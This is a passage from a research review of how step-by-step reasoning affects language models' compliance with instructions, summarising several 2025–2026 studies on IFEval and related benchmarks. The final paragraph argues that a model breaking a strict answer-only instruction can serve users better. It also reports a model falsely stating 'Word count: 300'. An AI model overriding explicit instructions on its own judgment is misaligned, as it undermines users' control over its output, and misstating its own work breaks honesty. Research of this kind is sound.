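It is also unclear how well the model learned *when* to check. Every training question appeared once with each mode, so the examples never showed which mode suited which question. A version trained on GPT-4's replies chose the checking mode for 54.1% of the flawed questions and about 20% of the GPQA questions, though it may partly have recognised the style of question from its training. In 27.5% of its replies to flawed questions, the text did not match the mode it had selected.

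### When reasoning lowers compliance

Prompting a model to reason step by step can make it worse at following simple instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that such prompting lowered accuracy on the IFEval benchmark in 13 of 14 models. The share of instructions followed fell from 75.2% to 59.0% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 90.6% to 90.2% in the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

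The researchers read the replies and found that reasoning helped with instructions that need some preparation, such as using the letter q six times or producing valid JSON. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and overlooked a simple rule about capital letters or word count. Models also broke rules by adding helpful extras, such as an English explanation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language. On average, attention to the instruction fell more when reasoning hurt.

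Li and colleagues also had each model review its reasoning and answer, and revise them if necessary. Seven of the 13 models with listed results scored higher this way than when they answered directly. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 63.6% without reasoning to 74.3% with reasoning and a review, but Llama-3-8B reached only 65.1%, still well below its original score. On a benchmark with more complicated instructions, most models did worse with a review than with reasoning alone. A model that can't reliably judge its draft may replace a good answer with a bad one.

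Training models to reason can also make them worse at following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths problems with added instructions about length, language or format. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in 50.7% of its replies. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths reasoning. Before training, it followed every instruction 16.0% of the time. Training it to imitate long chains of reasoning reduced this to 7.9%, and training it with rewards for correct answers reduced it to 10.5%. These rewards did not depend on whether the model followed the added instructions, unlike the checkable rewards that improve compliance.

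Models also followed a smaller share of instructions after longer reasoning. Harder problems could explain this, since they lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers made one small model continue reasoning each time it would have stopped. The share of instructions it followed still fell.

They then tested whether restating an instruction helps, by inserting a copy of it at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B followed every instruction in 59.3% of its replies, up from 43.8%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. In a much smaller model, compliance rose by only 4.5 points while correct answers fell by 9.3 points. A reminder just before the reply can therefore improve compliance, but it can also distract the model from the problem, much as oversteering does.

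### Counting rules and exact wording

Newer models lose less from reasoning on average. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning on and off, which is a fairer test than comparing models with different training. Reasoning lowered the share of IFEval prompts followed completely by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points in five Qwen3 sizes. It raised the share in three of four Hunyuan models and left it unchanged in the fourth.

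These averages are small because larger gains and losses largely cancel out. In Qwen3-14B, reasoning fixed failures on 4.8% of the prompts and caused new ones on 5.4%. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for a group of instructions about counting and structure, such as writing a minimum number of words, but fell by 8.5 points for rules about exact form, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase.

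Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some difference between them was inevitable. The Hunyuan results are better evidence because the groups stayed the same. In those results, reasoning improved compliance with the counting and structure rules by 10.6 to 20.1 points and reduced compliance with the exact-form rules by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

Length explains much of the harm. Reasoning sometimes made the final reply longer, and a longer reply is more likely to contain a stray comma. Comparing only pairs of replies with similar lengths reduced the loss on exact form from 8.5 points to about 2.

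Reasoning can also fail on the counting rules it usually helps with. Qwen3-1.7B had to write at least 300 words. It planned two poems of at least 150 words each, wrote 247 words in total and added "Word count: 300". Qwen3-4B had to use the letter i fewer than six times. It checked its headings letter by letter, settled on a total of five, and then wrote a reply that used the letter 69 times. Both models knew the rule and tried to follow it, but their counts didn't match the text they wrote. Lack of skill explains these failures at least as well as a failure to act on what they understood.

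The study also reports that copying activations between the two modes restored some failed replies. But as described, the copying should have had no effect. The prompt with reasoning on is identical to the beginning of the prompt with reasoning off, and a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the copied activations should match the ones they replaced. Small numerical differences between runs might explain the restored replies. The result is therefore weak evidence that the prompt's activations already contained the right information.

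### Instructions about the reasoning itself

*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about the language, format and length of their reasoning. None of the open models it covers, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, did so in more than a quarter of its reasoning texts, and compliance was worse on harder problems. This failure is separate from the ones on IFEval, because a model that does not follow instructions while reasoning may still follow them in its reply.

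Newer models also often write out reasoning even with their reasoning mode turned off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with this mode disabled or set to a minimum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Because the mode is a setting and not an instruction in the prompt, this result alone does not show that the model failed to follow an instruction. A strict instruction to give only the answer is a better test. In the five models whose reasoning mode could be fully disabled, that instruction raised the average share of answer-only replies to open-ended questions from almost zero to about 40%.

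Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on those questions but stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same questions to include possible answers, the models were much better at replying with the answer alone. Models may therefore sometimes break the instruction because they need intermediate steps to find the answer. In those cases, someone who cares more about a correct answer than a short one would be better off if the model broke the instruction.
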